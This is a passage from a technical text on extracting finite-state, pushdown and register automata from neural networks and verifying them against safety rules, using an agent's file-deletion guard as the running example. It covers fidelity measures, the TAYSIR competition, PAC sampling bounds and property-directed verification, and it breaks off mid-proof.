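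To extract an ordinary pushdown automaton, Sun and colleagues rounded the stack actions, so that values above 0.5 became a full push, those below −0.5 a full pop, and those in between no action. They also reduced the network's states to a small set, either with k-means or by rounding each neuron's value. From each combination of state and stack top they had found, they then fed in every symbol and recorded what happened.

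One of these networks, trained on 50 strings of parentheses no longer than eight symbols, correctly classified all strings of up to 20 symbols, about two million in total. On longer strings, small errors in the stack lengths accumulated and the network began to make mistakes. The extracted automaton had no such errors, and in a test on random strings of 50 to 100 symbols, it correctly classified every string that the network had misclassified.

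Sun and colleagues' network for the language 1ⁿ0ⁿ, a block of 1s followed by equally many 0s, needed several rounds of retraining on strings it had misclassified. Palindromes with a marked centre, such as "abcba", were harder still. The network has to compare symbols with the contents of the stack rather than just count, and it learned this only after they changed its design and added hints to the training. It then misclassified four of 29,523 test strings. The automata extracted from these networks were also correct for strings of any length.

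As with the grid method of Omlin and Giles, rounding removed the network's own errors, so a proof about the extracted automaton would not apply to the network on long strings. A developer could avoid this problem by deploying the automaton instead of the network.

### A grammar from a series of automata

Most recurrent networks have no external stack to read. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead infer nesting from the series of DFAs that L* produces as it runs. They combine these into a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that describes the same kinds of language as a pushdown automaton.

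Take the language aⁿbⁿ, which consists of "ab", "aabb", "aaabbb" and so on. In an ideal run, the first DFA accepts only "ab". The second also accepts "aabb", and the third adds "aaabbb". Each DFA is the previous one with an extra piece attached, and the piece always has the same form, an a followed by a b. It always goes in the same place, between the a and the b of the piece added before it. The algorithm concludes that this can continue forever and writes the grammar

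S → ab and S → aSb.

The second rule allows any number of further insertions. If we start from S and apply this rule twice, then apply the first rule, we get aSb, aaSbb and "aaabbb" in turn.

Actual runs are irregular because the network may have learned the language imperfectly, L* may add several pieces at once, and its first few DFAs are often completely wrong. The algorithm therefore counts how often each piece is added and ignores those added only once. When Yellin and Weiss left out this filter, the results became much worse.

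The method was tested on 15 languages. Each test involved training a small LSTM on 10,000 sampled words, extracting DFAs from it for up to 1,000 seconds, and comparing the resulting grammar with the intended one by hand. Ten grammars were correct, one was partly correct and four were wrong. For aⁿbⁿ, L* produced 18 DFAs, and the correct piece appeared as an addition 16 times. The method recovered the grammars for balanced brackets with two and four types of bracket, but with three types it missed some rules and added a false one.

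Three of the four failures involved pieces with alternatives, such as "either ab or cd". L* sometimes added one alternative in one DFA and the other in the next, and the algorithm could not combine them into a single rule. In the fourth failure, errors in the extracted DFAs led to a grammar that allowed unbalanced parentheses.

In these experiments, a grammar is correct if it matches the intended language, which may differ from what the network does. The two must differ at some depth, because a recurrent network with fixed precision can follow nesting only to a limited depth, as Yellin and Weiss point out. They intend the grammar to go beyond this limit and suggest using it to improve the network's answers on deeply nested input.

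That makes the grammar useful for recovering a rule but risky as evidence about the network. Suppose a network checks that an agent closes every temporary permission it opens, but fails to track permissions nested more than twelve levels deep. L* might produce DFAs that follow a regular pattern for the first six levels. The grammar would then describe correct behaviour at every depth, so checking it would not reveal the network's error. The filter adds to the risk because an irregularity that appears only once in the DFAs may reflect the network's actual behaviour rather than noise.

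A tester can still use the grammar to help find such a fault by generating valid words of increasing depth, changing each slightly so that it should become invalid, and running the network on both versions. The depth at which the network first gives a wrong answer shows where the grammar stops describing the network's behaviour.

### What a checker can decide about a pushdown automaton

A pushdown automaton can still be checked against a regular rule. The checker runs it alongside a DFA that accepts the forbidden words, just as it would with two DFAs. The combined machine needs only one stack because the DFA has none, and the rule holds if the combined machine accepts no word.

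The algorithm does not need to list the stack's infinitely many possible contents. It collects pairs of states (p, q) for which the machine can start in p and end in q with the stack unchanged, without ever removing anything that was there at the start. It begins with steps that do not touch the stack, then adds longer paths by joining two known paths end to end, or by placing a push before a known path and the matching pop after it. There are finitely many pairs of states, so the process stops, and it takes polynomial time. The result covers nesting of every depth, so an extracted model of an agent with nested subtasks could be checked completely against the three-state deletion rule.

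If the rule also needs a stack, for example because permissions have to be closed in the reverse of the order in which they were opened, a safety check must decide whether every word of one pushdown language belongs to another. No algorithm can do this in general. Running two pushdown automata side by side generally requires two stacks, and a machine with two stacks can simulate any computer program. Sun and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide even whether two pushdown automata accept the same language. Géraud Sénizergues later proved that equivalence is decidable for deterministic pushdown automata, but inclusion remains undecidable even for them.

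However, the check is possible for deterministic machines if the input symbol alone determines whether both machines push or pop. Their stacks then always have the same height, so a single stack of paired items can replace them. Balanced parentheses and aⁿbⁿ have this property, but palindromes do not, because the same letter causes a push before the centre and a pop after it. Someone designing the alphabet for a safety rule can often ensure this property by using separate symbols for opening and closing.

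### Registers for numbers

Suppose a user's confirmation includes a size limit, and the agent may delete a file only if the file is no larger than the latest limit. A DFA cannot express this rule when the limit can be any number, because each limit needs its own state, just as each number of saved-up confirmations did. Rounding sizes to "small", "medium" and "large" would make the alphabet finite, but the automaton could not tell whether a large file exceeds a large limit.

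A register automaton solves this by adding a fixed number of registers that each store one number. Its transitions can compare an incoming number with the stored ones and replace a stored number with the new one. The size rule needs one register. A confirmation stores its limit there, and a deletion is allowed if its size is at most the stored number. This automaton has only a few states but handles infinitely many limits.

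A checker can still search such a machine if its transitions depend only on which numbers are equal, smaller or larger. If the numbers can be any fraction, the checker only has to track the order of the values in the registers, not the values themselves. Two registers have three possible orders, since the first can be smaller than, equal to or larger than the second. Three registers have 13 and five have 541. There are finitely many combinations of states and orders, so the search always ends, but it takes much longer with each additional register.

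Hong and colleagues (2025) extract register automata from neural networks and check whether they are robust, meaning that small changes to the numbers in a sequence do not change the answer. Suppose the stated size limit is 100 and every number may be wrong by up to 1. Permission to delete a file of size 98 is robust, because even in the worst case the limit and the size are both 99. Permission to delete a file of size 98.5 is not robust, because the real limit could be 99 and the real size 99.5.

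This question depends on distances as well as order, and a changed number can affect later comparisons while it remains in a register. For a fixed number of registers, the check by Hong and colleagues runs in polynomial time. As with the product check, a tester has to confirm any fault on the network, and finding no fault tells the tester only about the automaton. For instance, a trained network might allow files up to 1% above the limit, while the automaton extracted from it compares sizes exactly. Tests with sizes just above and just below the limit are the best way to find such a difference, because random sizes would seldom fall close enough to reveal it.

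## How is agreement between automaton and network measured?

The fidelity of an extracted automaton is how often it gives the same answer as the network. Accuracy is how often either one gives the right answer to the task. Some researchers also measure alignment, which is how well the automaton's states match groups of hidden vectors in the network. A safety check on the automaton depends on fidelity, which neither accuracy nor alignment can replace.

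### Faithful copies and accurate ones

A network and an automaton that each classify 90% of words correctly can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of words, depending on how many of their mistakes fall on the same words.

In the TAYSIR competition, teams extracted simple models from trained networks. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *TAYSIR Competition*, describe a network trained to tell enzymes from other proteins that classified only 59.8% of test sequences correctly. The best automaton disagreed with the network on only 0.8% of sequences, so it closely reproduced a poor classifier.

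Another network had learned a regular language over four letters with 99.8% accuracy, but the best automaton any team found disagreed with it on 7.5% of words. The correct DFA for that language disagrees with the network only on the 0.2% of words the network gets wrong. If both figures were measured on the same kind of words, this DFA is far more faithful to the network than any automaton the teams found.

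High agreement can also mean little. On one network that had learned a nested language, one team's model disagreed on 7.26% of words and the organisers' baseline on 92.74%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if one model accepted every word and the other rejected every word. So a machine that ignores its input can probably reach about 93% agreement with this network, which makes the winning automaton's 99.3% look less impressive.

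For a safety check, the most important disagreements are words that the network accepts and the automaton rejects, because only these can be violations that checking the automaton would miss. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore use a one-sided error, the probability that a random word is one of these.

### Alignment with hidden vectors

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, trained recurrent networks on 59 regular languages and kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate. They labelled each hidden vector with the state that the correct automaton had reached on the same word. They then clustered the vectors and calculated the ambiguity of each cluster k:

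amb(k) = −Σ p(q) log p(q).

Here p(q) is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to state q, and the base of the logarithm is the number of states. Ambiguity is 0 if all the vectors belong to one state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the states.

With eight times as many clusters as states, k-means reached zero ambiguity on 58% of the networks. Average ambiguity was 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. A linear classifier given the correct labels separated the states perfectly in 91% of networks, so the vectors were often separable by state even when k-means failed to separate them. A third method, mean shift, reached zero ambiguity on 1,331 networks, but it sometimes made about 1,500 clusters out of 2,500 vectors, and a cluster with one vector can't be ambiguous. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that safety-critical applications cannot rely on clusters alone.

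Ambiguity also compares the clusters with the correct automaton, so it can miss a fault in the network. Take the faulty deletion guard, which allows everything after "ccc". The words "c", "cc" and "ccc" all lead to state C of the deletion rule, so a cluster of their three vectors has zero ambiguity, although the guard treats the third differently. (Measures of whether a model has a coherent picture of the world raise similar questions.)

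### Agreement by word length

The agreement rate depends heavily on how long the test words are. The faulty guard and the correct rule agree on every word of up to four letters. If every word of a given length is equally likely, they disagree on 0.4% of five-letter words and 3.8% of ten-letter words. The disagreement rate approaches 12.5% for very long words, because one random sequence in eight reaches "ccc" before it breaks the rule.

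Researchers often report a separate agreement rate for each word length. A rate pooled over all words up to a given length mostly reflects the longest ones, so it can hide disagreement on shorter words. For example, over a three-letter alphabet, two-thirds of all words of up to 12 letters have exactly 12.

Even a separate rate can overstate how well the automaton agrees with the network. Only about one in a million random 100-letter words obeys the deletion rule, since nearly all of them contain an unconfirmed deletion somewhere. An automaton that rejected every word of that length would therefore agree with a correct guard 99.9999% of the time. A useful test at length 100 needs words that obey the rule for most of their length.

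### Comparing probabilities

Language models need other measures, because two models will almost never give the same probabilities. The word error rate is the share of positions at which the most likely next symbol differs between the two models. Carrasco and colleagues extend it to the r most likely symbols and prove that it is zero exactly when both models have the same top r, even if the probabilities differ. In the two-state automaton from the previous section, o has a probability of 0.69 in the unconfirmed state and d has 0.01. If the network's probability for d were 0.15, o would still be the most likely symbol, and the word error rate would not change.

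Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, scores a ranking of the k most likely symbols. In the version that Weiss and colleagues used for probabilistic automata, it is

NDCG = Σ P(aᵢ)/log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σ P(bᵢ)/log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to k.

P is the network's probability, aᵢ is the symbol the automaton ranks i-th, and bᵢ is the symbol the network ranks i-th. A perfect score is 1. The formula uses the automaton's ranking of the symbols but not its probabilities.

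NDCG is a lenient measure. Suppose k is 2 and the network's probabilities are 0.69 for o and 0.20 for c. An automaton that ranks c first and o second still scores 0.78, and d, which the network ranks last, affects the score only if the automaton puts it in its top two. The single-state automaton for the SPiCe 1 network scored 0.891 even though it ignores its input. For the parity language, an n-gram model that could not represent the rule scored 0.991.

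Another approach is to compare the probabilities directly. Weiss and colleagues use the largest difference for any one symbol and call it the total variation distance. The usual total variation distance is half the sum of all the differences, which can be much larger. If ten symbols are each off by 0.05, the largest difference is 0.05 but the total variation distance is 0.25. Both measures use absolute differences, so, like the tolerance, they work poorly for rare events.

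The support difference rate, which Carrasco and colleagues also define, counts the symbols that are possible in one model and impossible in the other. It would expose an automaton that wrongly treats an unconfirmed deletion as impossible. However, it does not distinguish a probability of 0.0001 from one of 0.5, so it is useful for networks only with a cutoff or a sampling rule that removes unlikely symbols.

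TAYSIR's language-model track compared the probabilities of whole words and averaged the squared differences. If each symbol in a 20-symbol word has a probability of one half, the word has a probability of about one in a million. An automaton that gave this word zero probability would add only about 10⁻¹² to the squared error. The organisers multiplied the errors by a large constant to make them visible, but the measure is still unstable. *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) reports a scaled error for one model of 6,170 on the validation data and 0.0086 on the final test. A few high-probability words probably dominate the average.

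### From a sample to a guarantee

Suppose an automaton disagrees with its network on at least a fraction ε of words from some distribution. A random word from it then shows no disagreement with a probability of at most 1 − ε. The chance that n independent words all show none is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

If the automaton and network agree on all n sampled words, and n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε, the tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that their disagreement rate is below ε. This PAC guarantee requires 461 words when ε and δ are both 1%.

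δ is the risk, before sampling, that a bad automaton will pass. The probability that a passing automaton is bad also depends on how often the extraction method produces bad ones.

L* makes this test repeatedly, and each new hypothesis is another chance for a bad automaton to pass by luck. Angluin's correction is to allow a risk of δ/2 on the first equivalence query, δ/4 on the second, δ/8 on the third and so on, which together never exceed δ. After i earlier queries, the required number of samples is

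n = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + (i + 1) ln 2).

Khmelnitsky and colleagues set ε and δ to 0.0005, which requires about 16,600 words for the first query and about 1,390 more for each query than for the one before. Reducing δ a thousandfold to gain confidence would less than double the first number, while reducing ε a thousandfold to gain precision would multiply it by a thousand.

*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) shows that the same formula works for transformers, using a method for nested languages. But the samples must come from a fixed distribution and be independent of the learner. As the algorithm runs, it also tests the network on badly nested words. If the network accepts one, this proves that the network's language is not of the kind the method assumes. If it accepts none, no bound follows, because the learner's progress determined which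 words were tested. For the same reason, a tester who has run 10,000 targeted queries without finding a disagreement cannot use n = 10,000 in the formula.

A network trained on messy data may never match a small automaton perfectly, so some tests allow a few disagreements. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, accept a register automaton if it disagrees with the network on at most 30 of 600 samples. This gives 95% confidence that the two agree on at least 90% of inputs. The number of samples needed is ln(1/δ)/(2γ²), where 1 − δ is the confidence and γ is the difference between the 95% agreement required in the sample and the 90% guaranteed. Because γ is squared, reducing it to 0.0005, with the same δ as Khmelnitsky and colleagues, would require about 15 million samples.

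### One bad word in half a million

Suppose the deletion guard misbehaves on only one 12-letter word. There are 3¹², or 531,441, words of that length. If the tester draws them uniformly, about 4,600 samples without a disagreement certify a disagreement rate below 0.1% with 99% confidence. The chance that the bad word is among them is 0.9%, so the test will almost certainly pass.

The certificate is valid, since the true disagreement rate is about 0.0002%. It would also have been valid if the guard had failed on 500 of these words. To have a 99% chance of drawing the one bad word, the tester would need about 2.4 million random samples, more than four times as many as it takes to try every word once. Trying every word is practical at this length, but there are 3.5 billion words of 20 letters.

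Whether the failure matters depends on how often the word occurs in use. For example, the guard will fail every night if the word is the sequence of events in a nightly clean-up job.

### Which words to test

A PAC guarantee holds only for the distribution that supplied the test words. Khmelnitsky and colleagues choose each letter uniformly and stop with a fixed probability p at each step, so the average length is 1/p − 1. If p is 0.1, the average word has nine letters, and fewer than 0.05% of words have 73 or more. An automaton could be wrong on all of these long words and still satisfy an error bound of ε = 0.0005.

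Mayr and colleagues tried several distributions of words in the TAYSIR competition. Words of exactly 22 letters worked well for the networks that had learned regular languages, while lengths copied from the validation data worked better for three of the harder ones. In both cases they chose the letters uniformly. From the sixth network, which had learned a language over 64 symbols, they extracted a two-state automaton that passed its first PAC test and disagreed with the network on only 0.001% of the competition's test words.

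The winning team extracted an 18-state automaton from the same network, and its output differed from the network's on 0.002% of the test data. But Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, report that a stronger search found many counterexamples to this automaton. Near-perfect agreement on test data therefore did not establish even roughly how many states the network's behaviour requires.

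Training data is more realistic than random letters but has a different bias. Training pushes the network towards the right answers on those words, so its errors are more likely to be on other words. An automaton for the intended rule will then look faithful even if the network breaks the rule on unfamiliar input. For language models, Weiss and colleagues drew the test words from the network itself. This shows how well the automaton matches what the model usually writes, but gives little evidence about what the model does after an input it would seldom produce.

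Testing on deployment logs gives the closest estimate of the failure rate users will experience. But if an agent runs a million sessions a day, a disagreement rate just below 0.05% still allows almost 500 disagreements daily. Sessions from one user are often similar, so they are not independent samples, and the rate may change when users change their habits. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately instead of sampling them from ordinary use, and needs to find only one failure.

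Adversarial search looks for words on which the automaton and the network disagree. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, describes one such method, guided testing. The search doesn't measure how often the two disagree, but a tester can run it first and then estimate that rate by testing the final automaton on fresh random words.

It also makes sense to sample separately from rare groups of words that matter for the rule. For example, the faulty guard fails on one of the three five-letter words made up of "ccc" and two deletions, compared with one in 243 five-letter words overall.

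### The TAYSIR competition

TAYSIR took place in spring 2023. The organisers trained more than 10,000 networks and selected 11 classifiers and 10 language models. Each group included one transformer, and the rest were recurrent networks. The training data included artificial languages, proteins, natural language and software. The organisers left out networks that their baseline method could extract almost perfectly, and datasets on which no network had trained well. More than 40 teams registered, and seven submitted over 700 models in total.

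Each submission received a score, with lower being better:

score = ½ × error + ¼ × memory ratio + ¼ × time ratio.

For classifiers, the error was the fraction of hidden test data on which the submission disagreed with the network. The two ratios compared the submission's memory use and running time with the network's. The table shows results for some of the classifiers. Muškardin and colleagues won the competition overall, and Mayr and colleagues came second.

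| Network | What it had learned | Network's accuracy | Winner's states | Winner's disagreement | Runner-up's states | Runner-up's disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular language, 4 symbols | 99.8% | 7,708 | 7.5% | 38,400 | 8.4% |
| 2 | Regular language, 16 symbols | 99.8% | 8 | 0% | 9 | 0% |
| 6 | Regular language, 64 symbols | 99.7% | 18 | 0.002% | 2 | 0.001% |
| 7 (transformer) | Regular language, 64 symbols | 100% | 2 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
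| 8 | Enzymes | 73.0% | – | 32.7% | 1 | 32.7% |
| 9 | Nested language | 63.9% | about 200 | 0.7% | 33,700 | 3.1% |
| 10 | Nested language | 64.7% | about 1,500 | 1.5% | 18,300 | 5.2% |
| 11 | Enzymes | 59.8% | about 500 | 0.8% | 16,000 | 2.2% |

Networks 3 to 5 were as easy as network 2. On the last three networks, the winning automata were much smaller and more faithful than the runner-up's, which took 18 to 21 hours to extract. Nobody made progress on network 8. The runner-up tried several methods and found that longer extraction made the result worse, so it submitted a model that rejects every sequence. The winner's model was only 0.02 percentage points better than this one.

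Memory use was a poor measure of simplicity. Even a model that always gave the same answer used about 120 megabytes, nearly all of it for the surrounding software, and the amount varied with library versions. As a result, on network 2 a model with one error per 100,000 words beat two models with none. For a safety check, the number of states would be more informative, because it determines how many pairs a product search has to cover.

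In the language-model track, the winning team had the best score on nine of the ten networks. It divided the output probabilities into 10 to 200 intervals and extracted Moore machines with 55 to 1,412 states, each state labelled with an interval.

The TAYSIR organisers' website, *Transformers+RNN*, offers the competition's networks, data and evaluation scripts as a lasting benchmark, along with several transformers that the competition did not use. Some later studies built their own tests instead. Hong and colleagues used 19 tasks, mostly patterns in sequences of numbers, and da Silva and Yovine used 18 targets chosen for nested languages. Their fidelity figures are therefore not directly comparable with TAYSIR's or with each other's.

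## What does checking the automaton show about the network?

If a check finds no violations in the automaton, how much this shows about the network depends on how the tester compared the two. Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three ways of testing whether a network accepts only allowed words.

### Three procedures

Statistical model checking tests the network directly, without extracting an automaton. The tester draws random words and runs both the network and the specification automaton on each one. A word that the network accepts and the specification rejects is a violation. If a large enough sample contains no violations, the tester gets a PAC upper bound on how often the network violates the specification.

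The second procedure extracts an automaton and then runs the product check on it. Extraction can take a long time, because the automaton has to describe everything the network does, including behaviour unrelated to the rule. Any violation the check finds may also be spurious.

Property-directed verification, the alternating method from the first section, adapts the black-box checking of Peled and colleagues to networks. Whenever L* proposes a hypothesis automaton H, the product search looks for a forbidden word that H accepts. If there is one, the algorithm runs the network on it. It reports a violation if the network accepts the word, and otherwise returns the word to L* as a counterexample. If H satisfies the rule, the algorithm samples random words, looking for one that the network accepts and H rejects, and returns any such word to L* as well. If a large enough sample contains none, the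 algorithm stops and reports "property satisfied".

### A run on the deletion guard

Suppose the deletion guard has a new fault. When a confirmation comes directly after an o, the guard takes it as permission for every later deletion. It handles all other confirmations correctly. Property-directed verification could then go as follows:

1. L* first proposes a DFA with two states that rejects every word containing d. This DFA satisfies the rule, so the algorithm samples random words and finds "ocd", which the network accepts and the DFA rejects. The rule permits "ocd", so this is a counterexample to the DFA but not a violation.
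2. L* adds "ocd" and its prefixes to the table, along with a column for the ending d. The words "c" and "oc" now have equal rows, because the network allows a deletion after either. Only "oc" is an access word, so L* takes the transitions for both from "oc", where the permission is permanent. The new hypothesis is the three-state automaton from the first section, which allows everything after the first confirmation.
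3. The product search finds "cdd", as it did in the first section. The network refuses the second deletion, so the counterexample is spurious. L* adds "cdd" to the table, which separates "c" from "oc", and arrives at a DFA with six states.
4. The product search now finds "ocdd". The network accepts it, and the algorithm reports a violation.

The algorithm could have stopped sooner. L* had already run the network on "ocdd" in step 2 to fill in its table, but nothing checked the network's output against the rule. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) adds a monitor that makes this check for every query. In the paper's experiments on ordinary software, the monitor reduced the number of queries by about 5%.

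### What "property satisfied" guarantees

Suppose the final hypothesis H satisfies the rule, and take any forbidden word that the network accepts. H must reject this word, because H accepts only permitted words. The word is therefore also a disagreement between the network and H. Writing X \ Y for the words that are in X but not in Y, we get

L(R) \ L(A) ⊆ L(R) \ L(H), so Pr(L(R) \ L(A)) ≤ Pr(L(R) \ L(H)) < ε.

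The sampling test establishes the last inequality with confidence 1 − δ, so the bound on disagreements is also a bound on violations. This requires only the one-sided error from the previous section.

A reported violation is certain, because anyone can run the network on the word again and confirm it. A report that the property is satisfied means only that violations are probably rare under the sampling distribution.

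The proof also shows that the automaton adds nothing to this guarantee. Every violation is a disagreement with H, so a sample without disagreements contains no violations either. The tester could have checked the network's answers on the same words directly against the rule and obtained the same bound. The case for extracting an automaton therefore depends on how well it helps to find and explain violations.

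The number of samples needs some care, because the 2020 version of the paper appears to print it with the two parameters interchanged. Let p be the true probability that a random word is a violation, and p̂ the share of violations among n independent samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ when n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). The paper uses γ for δ, so the count should be log(2/γ)/(2ε²), but the paper gives log(2/ε)/(2γ²). The 2021 conference version, *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives the correct count.

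The misprint made no difference in the experiments, which set both parameters to 0.0005, but it would matter for other values. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the misprinted formula gives only 1,520 samples. A network that breaks the rule on 0.1% of words would then pass 22% of the time instead of at most 5%. Hoeffding's bound requires about 1.8 million samples for these values, but if the sample contains no violations, the simpler bound from the previous section requires only about 3,000.

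A similar transfer works for models that generate sequences. If the total variation distance between a model's distribution and an automaton's is at most 0.01, their probabilities of breaking any given rule differ by at most one percentage point. The two-state automaton has a 7% risk per session, so the model's risk would be between 6% and 8%. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a model's distribution is close to a weighted automaton's, and calls a positive result a "certificate of abstraction". The paper's method for building the automaton covers only one-layer transformers. Such a certificate also provides little information about violations rarer than the tolerance.

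### How the procedures compared

Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states over a five-letter alphabet and trained an LSTM on each. They kept only networks with more than 95% accuracy on their training data. For each network, they wrote up to five specifications, 138 in total, by turning some of the DFA's rejecting states into accepting ones. A network that had learned its language perfectly would therefore satisfy all its specifications. Each run had a limit of ten minutes.

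| Procedure | Average time | Violated specifications found | Average length of counterexample | Average number of network queries | Average states in final automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 | – |
| Extract, then check | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 | 319 |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 | 26 |

Extracting the automaton before checking it did worst by a wide margin. This method's time went into describing the network in detail before searching for a violation, and it had no way to recover if the violation it found was spurious.

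Sampling found 13 more violations than the property-directed method, probably because it could test far more words. Sampling used Hoeffding's count, which requires about 16.6 million words without a violation before a specification is accepted as satisfied. The property-directed method used the smaller count from the previous section, which starts at about 16,600, so it could accept a network whose violations were too rare to appear in a sample of that size.

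This seems to have happened several times. If the average of 21 seconds covers all 138 runs, at most four of them can have used the full ten minutes. In that case, at least nine runs must have ended with "property satisfied" even though sampling found a violation of the same specification. These verdicts are consistent with the guarantee, which allows violations on up to 0.05% of words, but they show that the phrase "property satisfied" can be misleading.

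On the seven contact-tracing networks from the first section, sampling also found a violation every time, and both it and the property-directed method took about half a second on average. Each chain from the property-directed method had two people and directly identified a contact that the network had wrongly assumed. The chains from sampling had 13 people on average and 71 in the longest case, so a developer would still have to work out which link was wrong. The property-directed method needed only a two-state automaton each time. Extracting the automaton first also led to two-person chains, but it took more than ten minutes per network and produced automata with 124 states on average.

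### Where the test words come from

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, the journal version, also compared three ways of choosing words to test the hypothesis. They used the same 138 specifications with a limit of five minutes per run:

- Uniform random letters led to 94 violations in an average of 89 seconds.
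- Words generated from the hypothesis, including both accepted and rejected ones, led to 109 violations in 38 seconds.
- A search guided by the network's output, which preferred words that the network was least sure about, led to 30 violations in 177 seconds.

Using the hypothesis to generate words helped to find violations, but when it finds none, the usual PAC guarantee does not hold. The distribution of words depends on the latest hypothesis, and the researchers also made repeated words less likely, so the samples were not fully independent. As with guided testing, the guarantee requires a fresh random sample.

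The journal version also tests robustness, which is whether small changes to a word change the network's answer. For the deletion guard, inserting a few o's into a permitted word should never cause a refusal. Khmelnitsky and colleagues ran a similar test on networks that had learned a communication protocol and the behaviour of an online shop, inserting meaningless events into words of 50 to 500 letters. The property-directed method usually took 10 to 20 seconds regardless of word length, while sampling took longer on longer words. All the networks passed, so the experiment compares speed but does not show how well the property-directed method finds robustness failures.

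### From one violation to a family

An automaton can also show that a violation belongs to a larger pattern. In one experiment, the property-directed method found that a network wrongly accepted "abcee". In the extracted automaton, the letters "abce" formed a loop, which suggested that the network would make the same mistake after any number of repetitions. Khmelnitsky and colleagues ran the network on "abce" repeated between 1 and 100 times and followed by "e", and it wrongly accepted all 100 words.

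They automated this test. For each prefix of a violation, the program finds the pair of states that the prefix reaches in the product and looks for loops that lead back to it. It inserts each loop between 1 and 100 times and runs the network on the resulting words. If more than 20 of these words are violations, the program reports a "faulty flow". It found one for 81 of the 109 violations.

In the deletion example, the letter o forms such a loop after "oc". Testing "ocodd", "ocoodd" and so on would show that the mistaken permission does not expire as more events occur, which "ocdd" alone would not show. Every word in this family that the network has accepted is certainly a violation, but it is still a guess, based on the automaton, that the pattern continues forever. A developer would learn nothing from loops after the second deletion, because no later event can undo a violation of this rule.

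### When guided search beats sampling

Sampling suited the random specifications because the networks violated most of them often enough for random words to expose the fault. Random words are much less likely to expose a fault that needs a particular sequence of events. Pellen and colleagues studied black-box checking on 77 models of real controllers and protocol implementations, where such faults are common. Checking every hypothesis took only 3.4% of the queries needed to learn the full model and then check it. In one case, hypotheses averaging 29 states revealed violations of five rules in a system with 3,966 states.

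On some of the simpler systems, they also compared black-box checking with tests generated from the specification alone. Black-box checking found every violation in all 50 repetitions. The tests found violations of about 70% of the broken rules, and only about a quarter of those rules had violations found in every repetition, even though the number of tests allowed was ten times the number of queries black-box checking had needed.

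These systems are finite-state machines, whereas a network can have irregularities that add states without revealing a fault, so the figures may be too optimistic for networks. They still suggest that a learned model is most useful when violations appear only after a long sequence of steps. For a safety check on a network, it makes sense to run the property-directed search first and then use the remaining time for random sampling.

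### Learning only the violations

In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) run L* on the language of violations, L(R) \ L(A), instead of modelling the whole network. This language contains the words that the network accepts but the rule forbids. To answer a membership query, the algorithm runs the network on the word and checks the word against the rule, so every yes is a real violation. If L* finds any violations, it builds an automaton that describes them.

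This method doesn't need a product search, so the rule doesn't have to be regular. It needs only a program that can tell whether a single word obeys the rule. The method can also compare two networks by learning the words on which they disagree. In one test, two networks both passed a check that they accepted only words from the fifth Tomita language. The comparison then showed that they were not equivalent, and one of them turned out to wrongly reject the empty word.

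Mayr and colleagues checked a network trained on the behaviour of a cruise controller. The rule was that the car may brake only if it has accelerated since it last braked, which is the deletion rule with different letters. They learned the violations directly and found none, with every run taking less than a second. They also tried to extract an automaton of the whole network ten times at two precision settings. This gave seven automata, five of which broke the rule. The network rejected every counterexample from these five, and two million more random words for each produced no real violation. The violations were therefore false alarms created by extraction, and the network probably obeyed the rule.

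The method also found faults that ordinary testing had missed. One network classified file-system logs as normal or anomalous, and in testing it had labelled no anomalous log as normal. But Mayr and colleagues found that it labelled as normal some logs containing message types that never occurred in the normal training logs. Finding the first violation took between one and six seconds on average. The automaton showed that the network could miss a suspicious message among the first two entries.

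Until L* finds its first violation, however, this method's table contains only zeros, its hypothesis rejects every word, and its equivalence test amounts to random sampling. Property-directed verification can use what it has learned about the network's normal behaviour to guide its search for a violation. In the deletion example, it reached the fault from the harmless word "ocd", while a method that learns only violations would have to hit a word such as "ocdd" by chance.

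A network trained on nested brackets of two types, with 99.6% accuracy, illustrates the risk. Mayr and colleagues checked it against its own grammar five times at each precision setting. At least three runs finished in time at each setting, but only one found a violation. For another network, which recognises a pattern in DNA, extraction of the full automaton never finished, while the direct method reported no violations even with ε and δ at 0.0001. That result comes from about 106,000 random sequences, so it is evidence about sequences of that kind and not about everything the network might accept.

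## What would a proof about the network require?

A statistical check can miss violations on a small fraction of words. Ruling them all out requires a proof that L(R) ⊆ L(A), which means that every word the network accepts obeys the rule. No algorithm can decide this for every recurrent network, but the proof for a particular network can still be short. For a tiny version of the deletion guard, it takes only six calculations.

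### No algorithm works for every network

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied recurrent language models built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such network and every PDFA, whether the two give each word the same probability.

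Their proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this in every case. The argument goes as follows:

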